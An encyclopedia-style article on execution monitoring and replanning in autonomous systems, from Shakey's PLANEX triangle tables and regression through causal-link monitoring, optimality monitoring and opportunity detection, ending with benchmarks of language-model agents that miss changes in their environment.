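# Execution monitoring and replanning in autonomous systems

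## What execution monitoring and replanning are

Execution monitoring means checking the world against a plan while a machine carries the plan out. Replanning means making a new plan when the old one no longer fits. Robots, spacecraft, driverless cars and programs that book travel or write software all need both, because plans depend on predictions of how the world will behave, which are often wrong. Research on the subject began in the early 1970s. Most of it belongs to automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs can work out what to do in advance.

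The term "execution monitoring" is used in slightly different ways. Fritz's survey *Execution Monitoring* (2005) includes revising the plan, while Lascarides's university lecture slides, *Planning and acting in the real world*, treat checking and revising as separate. The separation is useful because a system that detects problems well may still handle them badly.

### A plan and what it depends on

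A robot in an office building has to fetch a parcel from the mailroom and bring it to the office. A corridor joins the two rooms, with a door at the mailroom end that anyone may close. A *state* describes the relevant facts at one moment: where the robot and the parcel are, whether the door is open, and what the gripper holds. A *goal* is a condition that the final state must meet, here that the parcel is in the office. An action's *preconditions* are the facts that must be true for it to work, and its *effects* are the facts that it makes true or false. A *plan* is a set of actions, usually ordered, chosen in advance to reach the goal. A *planner* is a program that chooses these actions, and for this errand it might produce a plan with six steps.

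| Step | Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive from office to corridor | Robot in office | Robot in corridor |
| 2 | Drive through door into mailroom | Robot in corridor, door open | Robot in mailroom |
| 3 | Pick up parcel | Robot and parcel in mailroom, gripper empty | Gripper holds parcel |
| 4 | Drive through door into corridor | Robot in mailroom, door open | Robot in corridor |
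| 5 | Drive from corridor to office | Robot in corridor | Robot in office |
| 6 | Put down parcel | Robot in office, gripper holds parcel | Parcel in office, gripper empty |

The robot can also open the door if it is next to the door and its gripper is empty. The plan does not include this action because the door was open when the planner ran.

In their textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) write γ(s, a) for the state that follows when the robot performs action a in state s. If the preconditions of a do not hold in s, γ(s, a) is undefined. Applying γ once for each action in a plan π gives γ(s, π), the predicted final state, and the plan solves the problem if that state satisfies the goal g. The model behind γ assumes that nothing changes unless the robot changes it, that every action has exactly one outcome, and that the robot always knows its state.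 Ghallab and colleagues acknowledge that few if any real environments satisfy all these assumptions. Planners use such models because they are much easier to build and search than realistic ones.

*Automated Planning and Acting*, an earlier textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016), describes a robot on a similar errand and lists what can go wrong. An action may fail, for instance because a door is locked. Someone may put another object on the robot in the hallway, and because it can carry only one thing, it can still drive to the right room but can no longer pick up what it came for. A navigation error may take it to the wrong place. Or the plan may rest on a guess, such as that the object is in its usual place, which the robot can test only by going there.

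### The monitoring loop

A robot executes a monitored plan in a loop. It acts, observes the result, compares it with the model's prediction, diagnoses the cause of any difference, and decides what to do next.

Suppose the robot has just attempted step 2. The model predicts that it is now in the mailroom, but its position sensors place it in the corridor. Someone may have closed the door, a wheel motor may have failed, or the robot may be in the mailroom after all and the position estimate may be wrong. The right response depends on the cause. A closed door needs to be opened, a failed motor rules out every plan that involves driving, and a wrong estimate requires only another reading.

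Fritz points out that diagnosis can stop early if the current plan is right under every remaining explanation, since there is then no reason to tell the explanations apart. Skipping diagnosis altogether is riskier. For example, a robot's model may imply that its open-the-door action works on any closed door. If the door is locked, the action fails, and the planner runs again on the same model and produces the same plan, possibly forever. Fritz describes a proposal by Cushing and Kambhampati to correct the model before planning again, so that a robot with a broken gripper, for instance, stops making plans that involve lifting.

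Many differences between prediction and observation don't matter, such as when the robot is two centimetres to the left of where it should be or someone has moved a chair. Fritz therefore adds a separate step between diagnosis and replanning to evaluate whether a discrepancy affects the plan. In the toy problems of the planning literature it nearly always does, because those problems contain only facts that matter. In real settings, measurements rarely match predictions exactly, and most outside events have nothing to do with the task. But a designer can't just delete such details from the model, because some of them matter in some situations.

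### What a monitor can check

The check that needs the least computation tests only whether the next action's preconditions hold now. Lascarides calls this action monitoring. Its weakness is that it detects problems late. For example, if the door closes while the robot is still in the office, the check passes because step 1 requires only that the robot be in the office. The robot then drives the length of the corridor before monitoring detects the problem.

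Plan monitoring checks the rest of the plan by using the model to simulate the remaining actions from the present state. It tests each action's preconditions when its turn comes and the goal at the end. If everything holds, the plan is *valid*. With the door closed, the simulation fails at step 2, while the robot is still in the office and has time to do something else. This check takes one pass through the plan and needs up-to-date knowledge of a door that the robot cannot yet see, which may require a sensor in the corridor or a message from the building. The result also depends on how accurate the model is. A door that is closed now may be open again by the time the robot gets there, and a simulation in which only the robot moves will miss that.

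Neither check finds an *opportunity*, a change that makes a better plan possible although the current one still works. Suppose the mailroom has a normally locked side door that leads straight into the office, and a caretaker opens it while the robot is picking up the parcel. Steps 4, 5 and 6 all remain possible, so both checks pass and the robot takes the longer route. To catch the opportunity, the system has to check whether some other plan π′ also reaches the goal and has a lower cost than π. This requires searching through many possible plans, whereas plan monitoring checks only one.

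Ghallab and colleagues describe two procedures for deciding when to replan. One calls the planner after every action, which picks up opportunities but can be impractically slow. The other simulates the remaining plan after every action and calls the planner only when the simulation fails or the plan runs out. This will probably take less computation overall, but it misses opportunities. In their 2016 book, Ghallab and colleagues add a compromise in which planning runs in the background and the robot takes each action from the latest plan available. The robot no longer waits for the planner, but it may keep following an old plan when a short wait would have been better. According to *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011), real applications often also have domain-specific ways of detecting that revising the plan might be worthwhile.

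### Five ways to respond

Now suppose someone closes the door while the robot is in the mailroom with the parcel in its gripper. Three actions remain in the plan, and the robot can no longer carry out the next one.

The robot could *carry on* with its plan in case someone opens the door again. This needs no planning and is the right choice when the discrepancy is harmless. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski make it the default in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*. After an outside event, their monitor simulates the rest of the robot's program and intervenes only if the program would fail. When the discrepancy is not harmless, carrying on wastes time and may rule out other ways to recover.

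*Plan repair* changes the existing plan only as far as needed to make it work again. De Giacomo and colleagues use a simple form of it, which looks for the shortest sequence of actions that makes the remaining plan succeed when placed before it. The procedure tries every single action, then every pair, and so on. No single action helps the parcel robot, because it can't open the door with a full gripper. No pair works either. If the robot puts the parcel down and opens the door, it arrives in the office with nothing to deliver. With three actions, the robot can put the parcel down, open the door and pick the parcel up again, then continue with steps 4, 5 and 6.

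*Replanning* ignores the old plan and searches for a new one from the present state to the goal. If the building has another route through the loading bay and the yard, the planner may find a plan with three drives and a put-down, which is four actions compared with the repaired plan's six. The drawbacks are the new search and the disruption to the old plan. *Plan distance* measures this disruption by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. The repaired plan is at distance 3 from the old one because it adds three actions and drops none. The new plan is at distance 5 because it adds three drives and drops two.

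A new plan's distance from the old one can matter even if the new plan is shorter, because the change may break a *commitment*, something that other people or systems have built on the current plan. For example, a colleague may be waiting in the corridor to sign for the parcel when the robot is rerouted through the yard. Ghallab and colleagues mention commitments that are hard to cancel, resources already obtained for later steps, and users who get confused when a trivial problem produces a radically different plan. They also describe systems that try repair first and make a new plan only if repair fails. Repair is often quicker as well, though Fritz cautions that it need not be.

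The robot could also *give up*. This abandons the goal but saves the effort of pursuing it, and it is the only sensible course when no plan can reach the goal. Designers provide a *fallback*, a default action such as stopping or pulling over, for the robot to take after it gives up. Fallbacks can cause problems too. For example, a robot that stops in a doorway blocks the way for others.

Or it could *ask a human*, which is known as deferral. Someone nearby might open the door in seconds, but asking takes that person's time and attention, and causes a delay if nobody answers. People can help with more than breakdowns. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* describes a system that alerts the user to valuable opportunities and leaves the response to the user's judgement, which spares the system the hard decision of whether to search for a better plan.

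### Why a planner cannot prepare for everything

An alternative to replanning is *contingency planning*, in which the planner works out branches beforehand. For example, a robot might plan to open a door if it is closed, but go round by the yard if it is locked. When an anticipated event happens, the robot can switch to the right branch without stopping to plan.

However, the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each of the six steps can turn out in two ways, there are 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. With twenty steps there are more than a million. Describing the world instead of the steps doesn't help, because twenty yes-or-no facts also give more than a million states, and each further fact doubles the number. In 1987 Schoppers proposed "universal plans", which specify an action for every state from which the goal is reachable. Fritz considers this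 approach intractable because there are too many states.

Faster computers have not removed the problem. Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, report that computing a response to every possible observation in advance is still often infeasible for robots, for example when there are many objects to handle. The robot systems in their survey that use simple sequential plans assume while planning that actions will work, and plan again when an observation is unexpected. This makes planning easier and faster, but Wertheim and Brafman note that such a planner does not weigh possible outcomes against each other and has no incentive to gather information. The parcel robot, for example, would not check whether the door is open before setting out.

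More computing power would not let a planner prepare a branch for an event that its model does not contain. In 1977 John McCarthy named the *qualification problem*: nobody can write down every condition that has to hold for an action to have its intended effect. The door may be open but the floor behind it wet, or the parcel may be too heavy to lift. A monitor, however, needs only a description of what should have happened, so it can detect that the gripper is empty without identifying the cause. Finding the cause and choosing a sensible response may still be beyond the system.

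Contingency plans are still useful where problems are likely and easy to foresee, or where there will be no time to replan. According to Ghallab and colleagues, planning all actions beforehand is also necessary where risks are high or actions are irreversible, and engineers in such domains often simplify the environment to make it more predictable. Even a contingency plan requires monitoring, because the system has to detect when the condition for using it is met.

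### Three tradeoffs

Builders of autonomous systems, from a laboratory robot of 1972 to the driverless taxis and coding agents of 2026, have had to settle the same three tradeoffs. The first is how much to check. Every check takes time, computation or money, so a robot that stops every metre to check whether a door is open will miss few changes but arrive late. The second is how closely a revised plan should follow the old one. A new plan may work better but break commitments, while one that stays close to the original may be clumsy. The third is when a system should decide for itself and when it should refer the decision to a person. A system that asks too rarely will act on its own mistakes, but if it asks too often, people end up doing the work it was built to do.

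## Shakey: checking that the rest of a plan still works

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed the mobile robot Shakey between 1966 and 1972. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes a cart the size of a small refrigerator, with touch sensors, a rangefinder and a television camera that shook whenever the robot moved, hence the name. It had no arm, but it could push large boxes from room to room. One program, STRIPS, made its plans, and another, PLANEX, carried out and monitored them. *Monitoring the Execution of Temporal Plans for Robotic Systems* (Levine, 2012) calls this perhaps the earliest robotic system to make extensive use of execution monitoring.

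Most earlier work on problem solving in artificial intelligence dealt with chess, puzzles and theorems, where a move always has its intended effect, but Shakey's moves often failed to have theirs. STRIPS was far too slow to make a new plan after every action. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) reports tests in which STRIPS took about two minutes to find a plan with four actions and more than twelve minutes to find one with seven. PLANEX therefore needed a faster way to determine whether the existing plan would still work.

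### Triangle tables and kernels

Suppose Shakey is in room A and has to fetch a box from room B, and the door between the rooms is open. The plan has three actions:

1. Go through the door into room B.
2. Go to the box.
3. Push the box through the door into room A.

PLANEX stored such a plan in a *triangle table*. Each row lists the facts that one action needs, and the bottom row lists the goal. The columns separate facts that were true at the start from facts that an earlier action has to make true.

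| Needed for | True at the start | Made true by action 1 | Made true by action 2 | Made true by action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1: go through door | Shakey in A, door open | | | |
| Action 2: go to box | Box in B | Shakey in B | | |
| Action 3: push box into A | Box in B, door open | | Shakey next to box | |
| Goal | | | | Box in A |

The upper right of the table is always empty, because no action can rely on the effects of a later one. That gives the table its triangular shape. (The original tables also contained effects that nothing later relied on, but PLANEX ignored those while monitoring.)

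Just before action 2, the rest of the plan can succeed only if every fact that actions 2 and 3 and the goal require is either true already or will become true through action 2 or 3. The facts that must be true already are in the bottom three rows of the table, in the columns for the start and for action 1. Fikes and his colleagues called this rectangle a *kernel*. It contains "door open", although action 2 doesn't involve the door, because action 3 requires it. It leaves out "Shakey next to box" because action 2 will make that true. The plan has four kernels, one for each point from which it can continue.

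| Kernel | What must be true now | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shakey in A, box in B, door open | Actions 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Shakey in B, box in B, door open | Actions 2 and 3 |
| 3 | Shakey next to box, box in B, door open | Action 3 |
| 4 | Box in A | Nothing |

### Scanning from the goal backwards

Before each action, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal. It stops at the first true kernel and carries out the corresponding action. If nothing unexpected happens, Shakey performs actions 1, 2 and 3, then stops.

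Suppose instead that Shakey enters room B and finds that someone has left the box right beside the door. Shakey is already next to it, so kernel 3 is true and PLANEX skips action 2. If someone has pushed the box into room A, kernel 4 is true and there is nothing left to do. If the box slips away from Shakey halfway through the push, kernel 3 becomes false but kernel 2 is still true, so Shakey goes back to the box and tries again. If someone closes the door while the box is still in room B, no kernel is true and PLANEX has to call STRIPS.

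A simpler monitor would test only the kernel that should be true at that point and call the planner if it was false. Fikes and Nilsson point out that such a monitor would carry out unnecessary steps, and would replan when repeating a step was enough. Scanning backwards also corrected some of the planner's mistakes. STRIPS occasionally produced a plan in which one action exactly undid another, and PLANEX would skip both.

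Testing a fact took a lot of computation, because PLANEX had to run a theorem prover to check whether the fact followed from Shakey's model of the world. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, therefore arranged the scan to test each table entry at most once. "Door open" in the row for action 3 belongs to kernels 1, 2 and 3, so one failed proof rules out all three.

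Fikes illustrates the method with an imagined task in which Shakey has to push three boxes together using a faulty model of its surroundings. On the way to one box, it bumps into a box that is not in the model. It adds the obstacle to the model, and PLANEX repeats the action by a different route. Shakey then discovers that two of the boxes are already next to each other, so PLANEX skips a push. Finally, the door to the third box is closed, and no kernel is true. PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, and STRIPS finds five actions that bring the box round through another room and make the last kernel before the goal true. Shakey can then finish with the final action of the old plan. Fikes calls this replanning, but it is closer to plan repair, because the new actions lead back into the existing plan.

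PLANEX could also make some changes to a plan without calling STRIPS, because its plans had blanks in place of particular rooms and doors. The task filled in some of the blanks, and PLANEX could fill in the rest with anything that made a kernel true. *Research and Applications* (Raphael, Duda and colleagues, 1971) describes a planned experiment to demonstrate this. Shakey would go from one room through a second into a third, and the researchers would put a box in front of the door to the third room. Fikes and colleagues report a filmed run with this kind of obstruction, in which Shakey found the blocked door after entering the second room. PLANEX then filled in the blanks differently, and the robot went through a fourth room to reach the third.

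### Regression

Fikes gives a rule for computing the kernels. For a plan with actions a₁ to aₙ, the last kernel Kₙ₊₁ is the goal. Each earlier kernel follows from the one after it:

Kᵢ = PRE(aᵢ) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ \ ADD(aᵢ))

Here PRE(aᵢ) is the preconditions of action aᵢ, and ADD(aᵢ) is the facts that it makes true. Kᵢ contains everything that must be true after the action, except what the action itself makes true, plus the action's preconditions. In the box example, K₄ is "box in A". Action 3 makes this true, so K₃ contains only the three preconditions of action 3. Going back through action 2 removes "Shakey next to box" and adds "Shakey in B".

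This procedure, called *regression*, gives the weakest condition under which the remaining plan works, meaning one that includes only what the plan needs. The rule assumes that no action destroys a fact the plan still needs afterwards, which is true of any plan that was correct originally. PLANEX's kernels could be slightly too strict, because a precondition can sometimes be true for several reasons and, as Raphael and colleagues acknowledge, the table recorded only the one STRIPS had found.

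The system could also check the rest of the plan by simulating it forwards from the current state, but it would have to repeat the simulation every time the state changed. Regression does most of the computation before execution, so the system then only has to test whether a short list of facts is true.

The list also lets the monitor ignore irrelevant changes. Shakey's model contained about 170 statements, including the positions of walls and the focus setting of the camera. A monitor that compared the whole model with the predicted state would raise an alarm whenever someone moved a box that had nothing to do with the task. With only twenty yes-or-no facts, a complete prediction matches just one of the 1,048,576 possible states, whereas a kernel with three facts is true in 131,072 of them, although some of those states may be physically impossible. Even so, according to *Approximately Optimal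 Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, it is much more common for systems to replan whenever they reach an unanticipated state than to monitor everything that future actions need.

### Causal links

A triangle table puts all the actions in a fixed order, which many plans don't need. A *partial-order plan* specifies only the orderings that matter, for example that the robot must reach the box before pushing it. A system can monitor such a plan using *causal links*. A causal link records that one action makes a fact true for a later action, and that the fact must stay true in between. Each entry that PLANEX monitored in the action columns of a triangle table is, in effect, a causal link from the action above it to the action in its row.

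SIPE, a planning system that Wilkins developed at SRI, applied this idea to partial-order plans (Wilkins, 1984, *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*). According to *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2011), SIPE monitors causal links and, if one breaks, tries to repair the plan or makes a new one.

Levine, who built a later system called Pike at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the example of a robot arm to show why watching the links is better than checking each action just before it starts. The arm has 20 seconds to put block 2 on block 3 and then block 1 on block 2. Each arm movement takes 2 seconds, and opening or closing the gripper takes 1 second. Block 2 is in place after 6 seconds, but it falls off half a second later.

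A robot that checks only the next action's preconditions still picks up block 1, because that action doesn't depend on where block 2 is. It detects the problem at 11 seconds, when it is about to put block 1 on block 2, which isn't there. Its gripper is full, so it has to put block 1 down before it can deal with block 2, and it finishes after 26 seconds. Pike monitors the causal link from stacking block 2 to stacking block 1 the whole time. It detects the fall immediately, while the gripper is empty, and the robot finishes after 18.5 seconds.

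These times come from adding up the durations of the actions and don't include time for making a new plan. A planner that took more than 1.5 seconds would miss the deadline even with Pike's early warning. In simulations, Pike took about 20 to 80 milliseconds to detect that a plan was no longer valid.

Pike also handles plans in which the duration of an action is uncertain. For example, two actions may each switch on a light that a third action needs, and nobody can tell in advance which will finish last. Before execution, Pike lists both actions as candidates for the causal link. During execution, it monitors the link from whichever finished last. When a link breaks, Pike returns the facts that contradict each other. Levine's robot could therefore explain out loud why it could no longer stack a particular block.

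### Regression when the order is open

A system that only watches the links of the remaining plan can't determine whether it could continue from another point in the plan, which PLANEX could do. Muise and colleagues extended regression to partial-order plans to make this possible. Suppose a robot has to close a window and switch off a lamp, in either order, and a planner puts the window first. Before the robot starts, someone switches off the lamp and locks the lamp's room. Closing the window would now complete the task. But a monitor that keeps to the planner's order can continue only if one of three conditions holds: the robot can reach both the window and the lamp; the window is closed and the robot can reach the lamp; or both jobs are done. None of these is true, so the monitor calls the planner unnecessarily. Under the opposite order, closing the window comes last and requires only that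 the lamp is off and the robot can reach the window, both of which are true.

Their method works back from the goal through all the permitted orders of the plan's actions at once, processing the parts they have in common only once. It then compiles the resulting conditions into a decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that leads from the current state to the next action. If the plan can be finished in several ways, the diagram selects the one with the fewest actions left.

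Muise and colleagues tested the method on problems from five domains of an international planning competition. Even for plans with a single fixed order, the diagram found the next action 2 to 17 times faster than testing the conditions one at a time, though the saving was sometimes only milliseconds. Allowing different orders let the system continue in up to 2.5 times as many states, counting states that could never occur, but made no difference in some problems. The gains were much larger in artificial problems designed to have few ordering constraints or several ways to make the same fact true. In one set of these, where random events kept making facts false, the new method always reached the goal, while the fixed-order monitor's chance of reaching it fell towards zero as the plans got longer.

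This flexibility takes more memory and preparation time. If k actions can go in any order, there are 2ᵏ − 1 different conditions, and Muise and colleagues found this unwieldy above 15 actions.

### Limits of the check

All these methods require the system to find out whether facts are true. PLANEX accepted whatever the sensors reported. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge that it did not allow for sensor error when a fact in a kernel came out false, or look again when it couldn't tell whether a fact was true. Wilkins assumed that SIPE would receive new information as logical statements, so another program had to produce them from sensor data. Although "door open" is in the kernel from the beginning, PLANEX can't detect a closed door until Shakey gets close enough to see it.

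A true kernel guarantees success only if the remaining actions also have the effects given in their descriptions. Suppose the box is too heavy for Shakey to move. After a failed push, the robot is still next to the box, the box is still in room B and the door is still open, so kernel 3 is still true and PLANEX repeats the push. Fikes's published algorithm does not limit the number of attempts. Fikes and colleagues wanted a robot to learn from such failures by removing the expected effect from the action's description, restricting the action's preconditions or changing how it performs the action, but they had no algorithm for doing so.

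Finally, testing kernels misses most opportunities, because a plan can remain valid after it has stopped being a good one. PLANEX can take advantage of luck only when it moves Shakey further along its existing plan. Fikes and Nilsson describe preferring the old plan as a rule of thumb that assumes replanning takes a lot of computing time. That assumption was reasonable when finding a seven-action plan took twelve minutes. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, later worked on how to monitor whether a plan is still the best available.

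## Noticing that a better plan has become possible

A robot has to take a parcel from a storeroom to an office. The route along the main corridor takes 10 seconds. The route along a back passage takes 12, because the door from the passage into the office is shut and the robot, which can't open it, would have to go round through the kitchen. The planner therefore chooses the corridor. Just after the robot sets off, a caretaker opens the door, and the passage route now takes only 8 seconds. Turning back takes 1 second, so switching would take 9 seconds in total and save 1.

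A monitor that checks only whether the plan still works misses this saving. The saving is also easy to lose. If turning back cost 3, the robot would do better to carry on. If it learns about the door only after covering a stretch of corridor that costs 2, the rest of its plan costs 8 and switching no longer saves anything.

### Why opportunities are harder to detect than failures

Regression can list in advance the facts that a plan needs, but a lower-cost plan may use rooms and doors that the current one doesn't. Determining whether any plan from the current state has a cost below 10 is itself a planning problem.

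Reliably noticing that a better plan has become possible can be as hard as planning itself. We can add to any hard planning problem an extremely expensive action that achieves the goal directly, such as hiring a courier, and a power switch that must be on before any other action works. While the power is off, hiring the courier is the only plan. When someone turns the power on, a better plan exists only if the original problem has a solution, so a monitor that was always right would have to solve that problem.

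Nebel and Koehler (1995) showed in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that, in the worst case, reusing an old plan offers no provable gain in efficiency over making a new one. Fritz and McIlraith point out that this is true even if the old and new problems are very similar. Real problems are often much easier than the worst case, but this isn't guaranteed.

An autonomous system could call its planner after every change, if the planner is fast enough. Fritz and McIlraith worked with football-playing robots that observed the field about ten times a second and had to decide after each observation whether to replan. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) reports that, on three maps, finding a route plan took longer than the plan then remained valid in 0.6%, 10.8% and 11.1% of cases. In such cases, a robot that relied on replanning might never leave its starting point.

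### Recording why the planner rejected an alternative

*Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) proposed monitoring the reasons behind a planner's choices. It concerns plans that take hours or days to make, such as those for a holiday or a military operation, so the world may change during planning. Whenever the planner, Prodigy, chooses between alternatives, it sets up monitors on the facts that influenced the choice. Earlier systems already monitored the facts that supported the chosen plan. The new idea was to also monitor the facts that counted against the alternatives.

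For example, a planner would prefer to land a helicopter in Washington, but Washington is foggy, so it plans a landing in Pittsburgh. It then monitors the weather in both cities. Fog in Pittsburgh would make the current plan unusable. If Washington cleared, the plan would still work, but the reason for choosing it would be gone, so the monitor would suggest a *jump* back to the rejected Washington landing.

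Monitoring can also prompt a planner to add or cut steps. In one test problem, taken from military planning, the goal was to make a river impassable, which required destroying every crossing that troops could use. The planner monitored the set of crossings, adding a goal to destroy any new one and cutting the steps for destroying any that went out of use.

Veloso and colleagues tested jumps on an artificial problem that required a chain of up to about 30 actions. Partway through planning, they made two facts true so that a single action could achieve the goal. With monitoring, Prodigy jumped to the short plan and finished sooner. It saved less time when the change came later, because it had already done more work on the long plan.

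In the parcel example, a monitor on the door would fire, but the method couldn't compare 8 with 10 because it ignored differences in the cost of actions. The method also covers only alternatives the planner considered. Veloso and colleagues were still working on how to decide whether to act when a monitor fires. Sensing took few resources in their experiments, but they expected it to become a burden with many monitors.

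### Recomputing only what a change affects

Fritz and McIlraith's method compares costs. It uses a planner based on A* search, which builds many partial plans and always extends the one with the lowest value. The value is the cost of the actions so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. When the search finds the best plan, many partial plans remain unfinished. None has a lower value than the best plan, so none can lead to a lower-cost plan. The method stores these unfinished plans with the best plan, along with action sequences that the search rejected as impossible.

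For each stored alternative, the method uses regression to write its preconditions and value as formulas about the current state. Fritz and McIlraith give the example of an agent that buys goods at one of two markets and takes them to a depot. Leaving out the estimate, the cost of each plan is:

cost = drive to market + (number of items × price) + drive to depot

Suppose the two drives cost 4 in total for market 1 and 10 for market 2, and the price per item is 3 at market 1 and 2 at market 2. For five items, market 1 is cheaper, at 4 + 15 = 19 against 10 + 10 = 20. If the order grows to eight items, market 1 costs 28 and market 2 costs 26. Both cost formulas contain the number of items, so the monitor recomputes both and calls the planner. If the price changes at a third market that appears in no formula, the monitor recomputes nothing.

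The monitoring algorithm, monoplex, lists the facts that differ from the prediction and recomputes only the formulas that mention them. It calls the planner if the current plan has stopped working or if a possible alternative now has a lower value. In the parcel example, going through the door is one of the stored impossible sequences. When the door opens, this sequence becomes possible, with a value below 10 even if the designer has included the cost of turning back. In an earlier survey, Fritz argued for modelling such costs explicitly rather than using a vague rule that a new plan should resemble the old one.

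Fritz and McIlraith tested monoplex on nine shopping problems. They solved each problem, then changed one number by up to 50% or flipped one yes-or-no fact, which gave 2,574 test cases. Monoplex was on average 209 times faster than planning from scratch and was slower in only 8 cases. The change affected 1.18% of the preconditions that a new search would have evaluated. Monoplex confirmed that the plan was still the best in 1,785 cases and found that it no longer worked in 105. In the other 684 cases, it triggered replanning because an alternative looked better, but the old plan was still the best in 340 of these.

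These false alarms occur because an unfinished alternative may look better than the current plan but turn out to be worse or lead nowhere. Finding out requires more planning, and Fritz and McIlraith doubted that an exact test could be faster than replanning. They accepted false alarms to rule out misses. If the model and the observed state are correct, any plan that monoplex continues with is guaranteed to be optimal. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2009) later used similar ideas to update a search when the world changes during planning.

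The guarantee holds only if the original plan is optimal, and finding an optimal plan can take far longer than finding a good enough one. Daniel Borrajo and Manuela Veloso consider this requirement unrealistic for many robots. They developed two methods that work with any planner and look only for particular kinds of savings.

### Cutting actions that are no longer needed

In *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024, first appeared at a robotics conference in 2021), Borrajo and Veloso look for actions that a robot can drop. In their three-room example, the robot starts in room 3 and has to pick up object 1 from room 1 and object 2 from room 2, preparing each object before grasping it.

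Before execution, the algorithm works backwards through the plan, keeping a list of facts still needed. The list starts with only the goals. When the algorithm reaches an action that makes a listed fact true, it records a causal link, removes the fact from the list, and adds the action's preconditions.

| Step | Action | Fact it provides | What needs the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move to room 1 | Robot in room 1 | Steps 2, 3 and 4 |
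| 2 | Prepare object 1 | Object 1 prepared | Step 3 |
| 3 | Grasp object 1 | Robot holds object 1 | Goal |
| 4 | Move to room 2 | Robot in room 2 | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 5 | Prepare object 2 | Object 2 prepared | Step 6 |
| 6 | Grasp object 2 | Robot holds object 2 | Goal |

Each of the six facts in the third column is a possible opportunity, because if it becomes true in some other way, the robot may not need the action that was supposed to provide it. After each action, the robot therefore senses only these facts and the effects of that action.

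Suppose that after step 1, another robot hands over object 2. Step 6 no longer has a purpose, so the algorithm removes it. It also removes step 5, which provided a fact only for step 6, and step 4, which took the robot to room 2 only for steps 5 and 6. The robot prepares and grasps object 1 and finishes after three actions instead of six, without another call to the planner. PLANEX couldn't do this, because it can skip ahead to a later step but can't keep steps 2 and 3 while dropping the ones after them.

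Borrajo and Veloso tested the method in simulation on three tasks. The first was a larger version of the rooms example. In the second, a robot asked people survey questions, and people sometimes answered a later question early. In the third, a robot had to cut set quantities of ingredients, and an ingredient could turn out to be larger than expected. The original plans had between 14 and 385 actions. The probability of an opportunity at each time step was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. The baseline system replanned whenever the world differed from the prediction.

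The baseline needed up to about a hundred times as much computation, and in two of its three runs it failed to finish the longest survey task within the 30-minute limit. But it found slightly shorter courses of action, because a planner can find improvements that cutting alone can't. The table gives results for problems with 20 objects, people or ingredients and an opportunity probability of 0.1.

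| Task | Actions in original plan | Actions carried out with cutting | Actions carried out with constant replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 59 | 51 | 49 |
| Survey | 120 | 95 | 93 |
| Cooking | 185 | 96 | 96 |

The speed comparison makes the method look better than it should. The simulated robot perceived five new objects, people or ingredients after every action, and the baseline planned again each time, although these additions had no bearing on the task. Borrajo and Veloso didn't test a monitor that called the planner only when one of the listed facts changed, which would have been harder to beat.

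### Finding a different action

Cutting doesn't help in the parcel example, because no action in the corridor plan opens the door, so "door open" isn't on the list. *Computing Opportunities to Augment Plans for Novel Replanning during Execution* (Borrajo and Veloso, 2021) covers some cases of this kind. It defines an opportunity as a fact that is false at the start, that no action of the robot can change, and that, if it became true, would allow an action outside the plan to do the same job as one in it.

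In Borrajo and Veloso's example, a robot needs three documents that are locked in a briefcase it is carrying. It has no key, so it plans to collect copies from three rooms. Many modern planners delete impossible actions before searching, including "take the document out with the key", so their search leaves out anything a key would make possible. Borrajo and Veloso's algorithm goes back through the finished plan and looks for these deleted actions. It finds that the key would provide another way to get the documents, and adds "has key" to the facts to monitor.

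Moving to another room costs 10 and picking up a document costs 1. If the robot finds the key after collecting the first copy, the rest of its plan costs 22, whereas taking the other two documents from the briefcase costs 2. The briefcase might be empty, so the system still calls the planner before switching, and it switches only if the new plan has a lower cost. In tests with 5 to 40 documents, it took about a tenth as long as a system that replanned after every change, and the robot's actions cost almost the same. When the key turned up early, the cost fell by 80–90%. However, the tests used only this task, which Borrajo and Veloso designed as an illustration.

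This method would detect the open door in the parcel example, because the robot can't open the door itself and going through it leads into the office, as the last step of the corridor plan does. If the door led into a room that the plan doesn't visit, the two actions would have different effects and the method would miss the opportunity. It would also miss it if the robot had a slow way of opening the door, because the definition excludes facts that the robot can change.

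In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) group these methods with others for working out how a plan would change if its starting assumptions were different. They found very few systems that combine even two kinds of change, such as a different starting state and a different goal. Some recent robots don't look for savings at all. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) describes one that replans for a newly seen object only if the object requires extra actions, such as a phone lying where a mug has to go.

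### Shortcuts that language-model agents ignore

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps. Such an agent usually has no list of facts to monitor, so it relies on the model to look again and recognise what matters. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks such as arranging a dinner in a simulated city. In one example, the chosen restaurant becomes unavailable while another extends its opening hours. When such changes could happen during a task, scores fell by 70–79% compared with the same tasks in an unchanging city, mainly because agents didn't check for new information. Similarly, in 36.3% of the relevant episodes in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave identical assessments of their environment before and after it changed. The figure for GPT-6-Luna was 65.6%.

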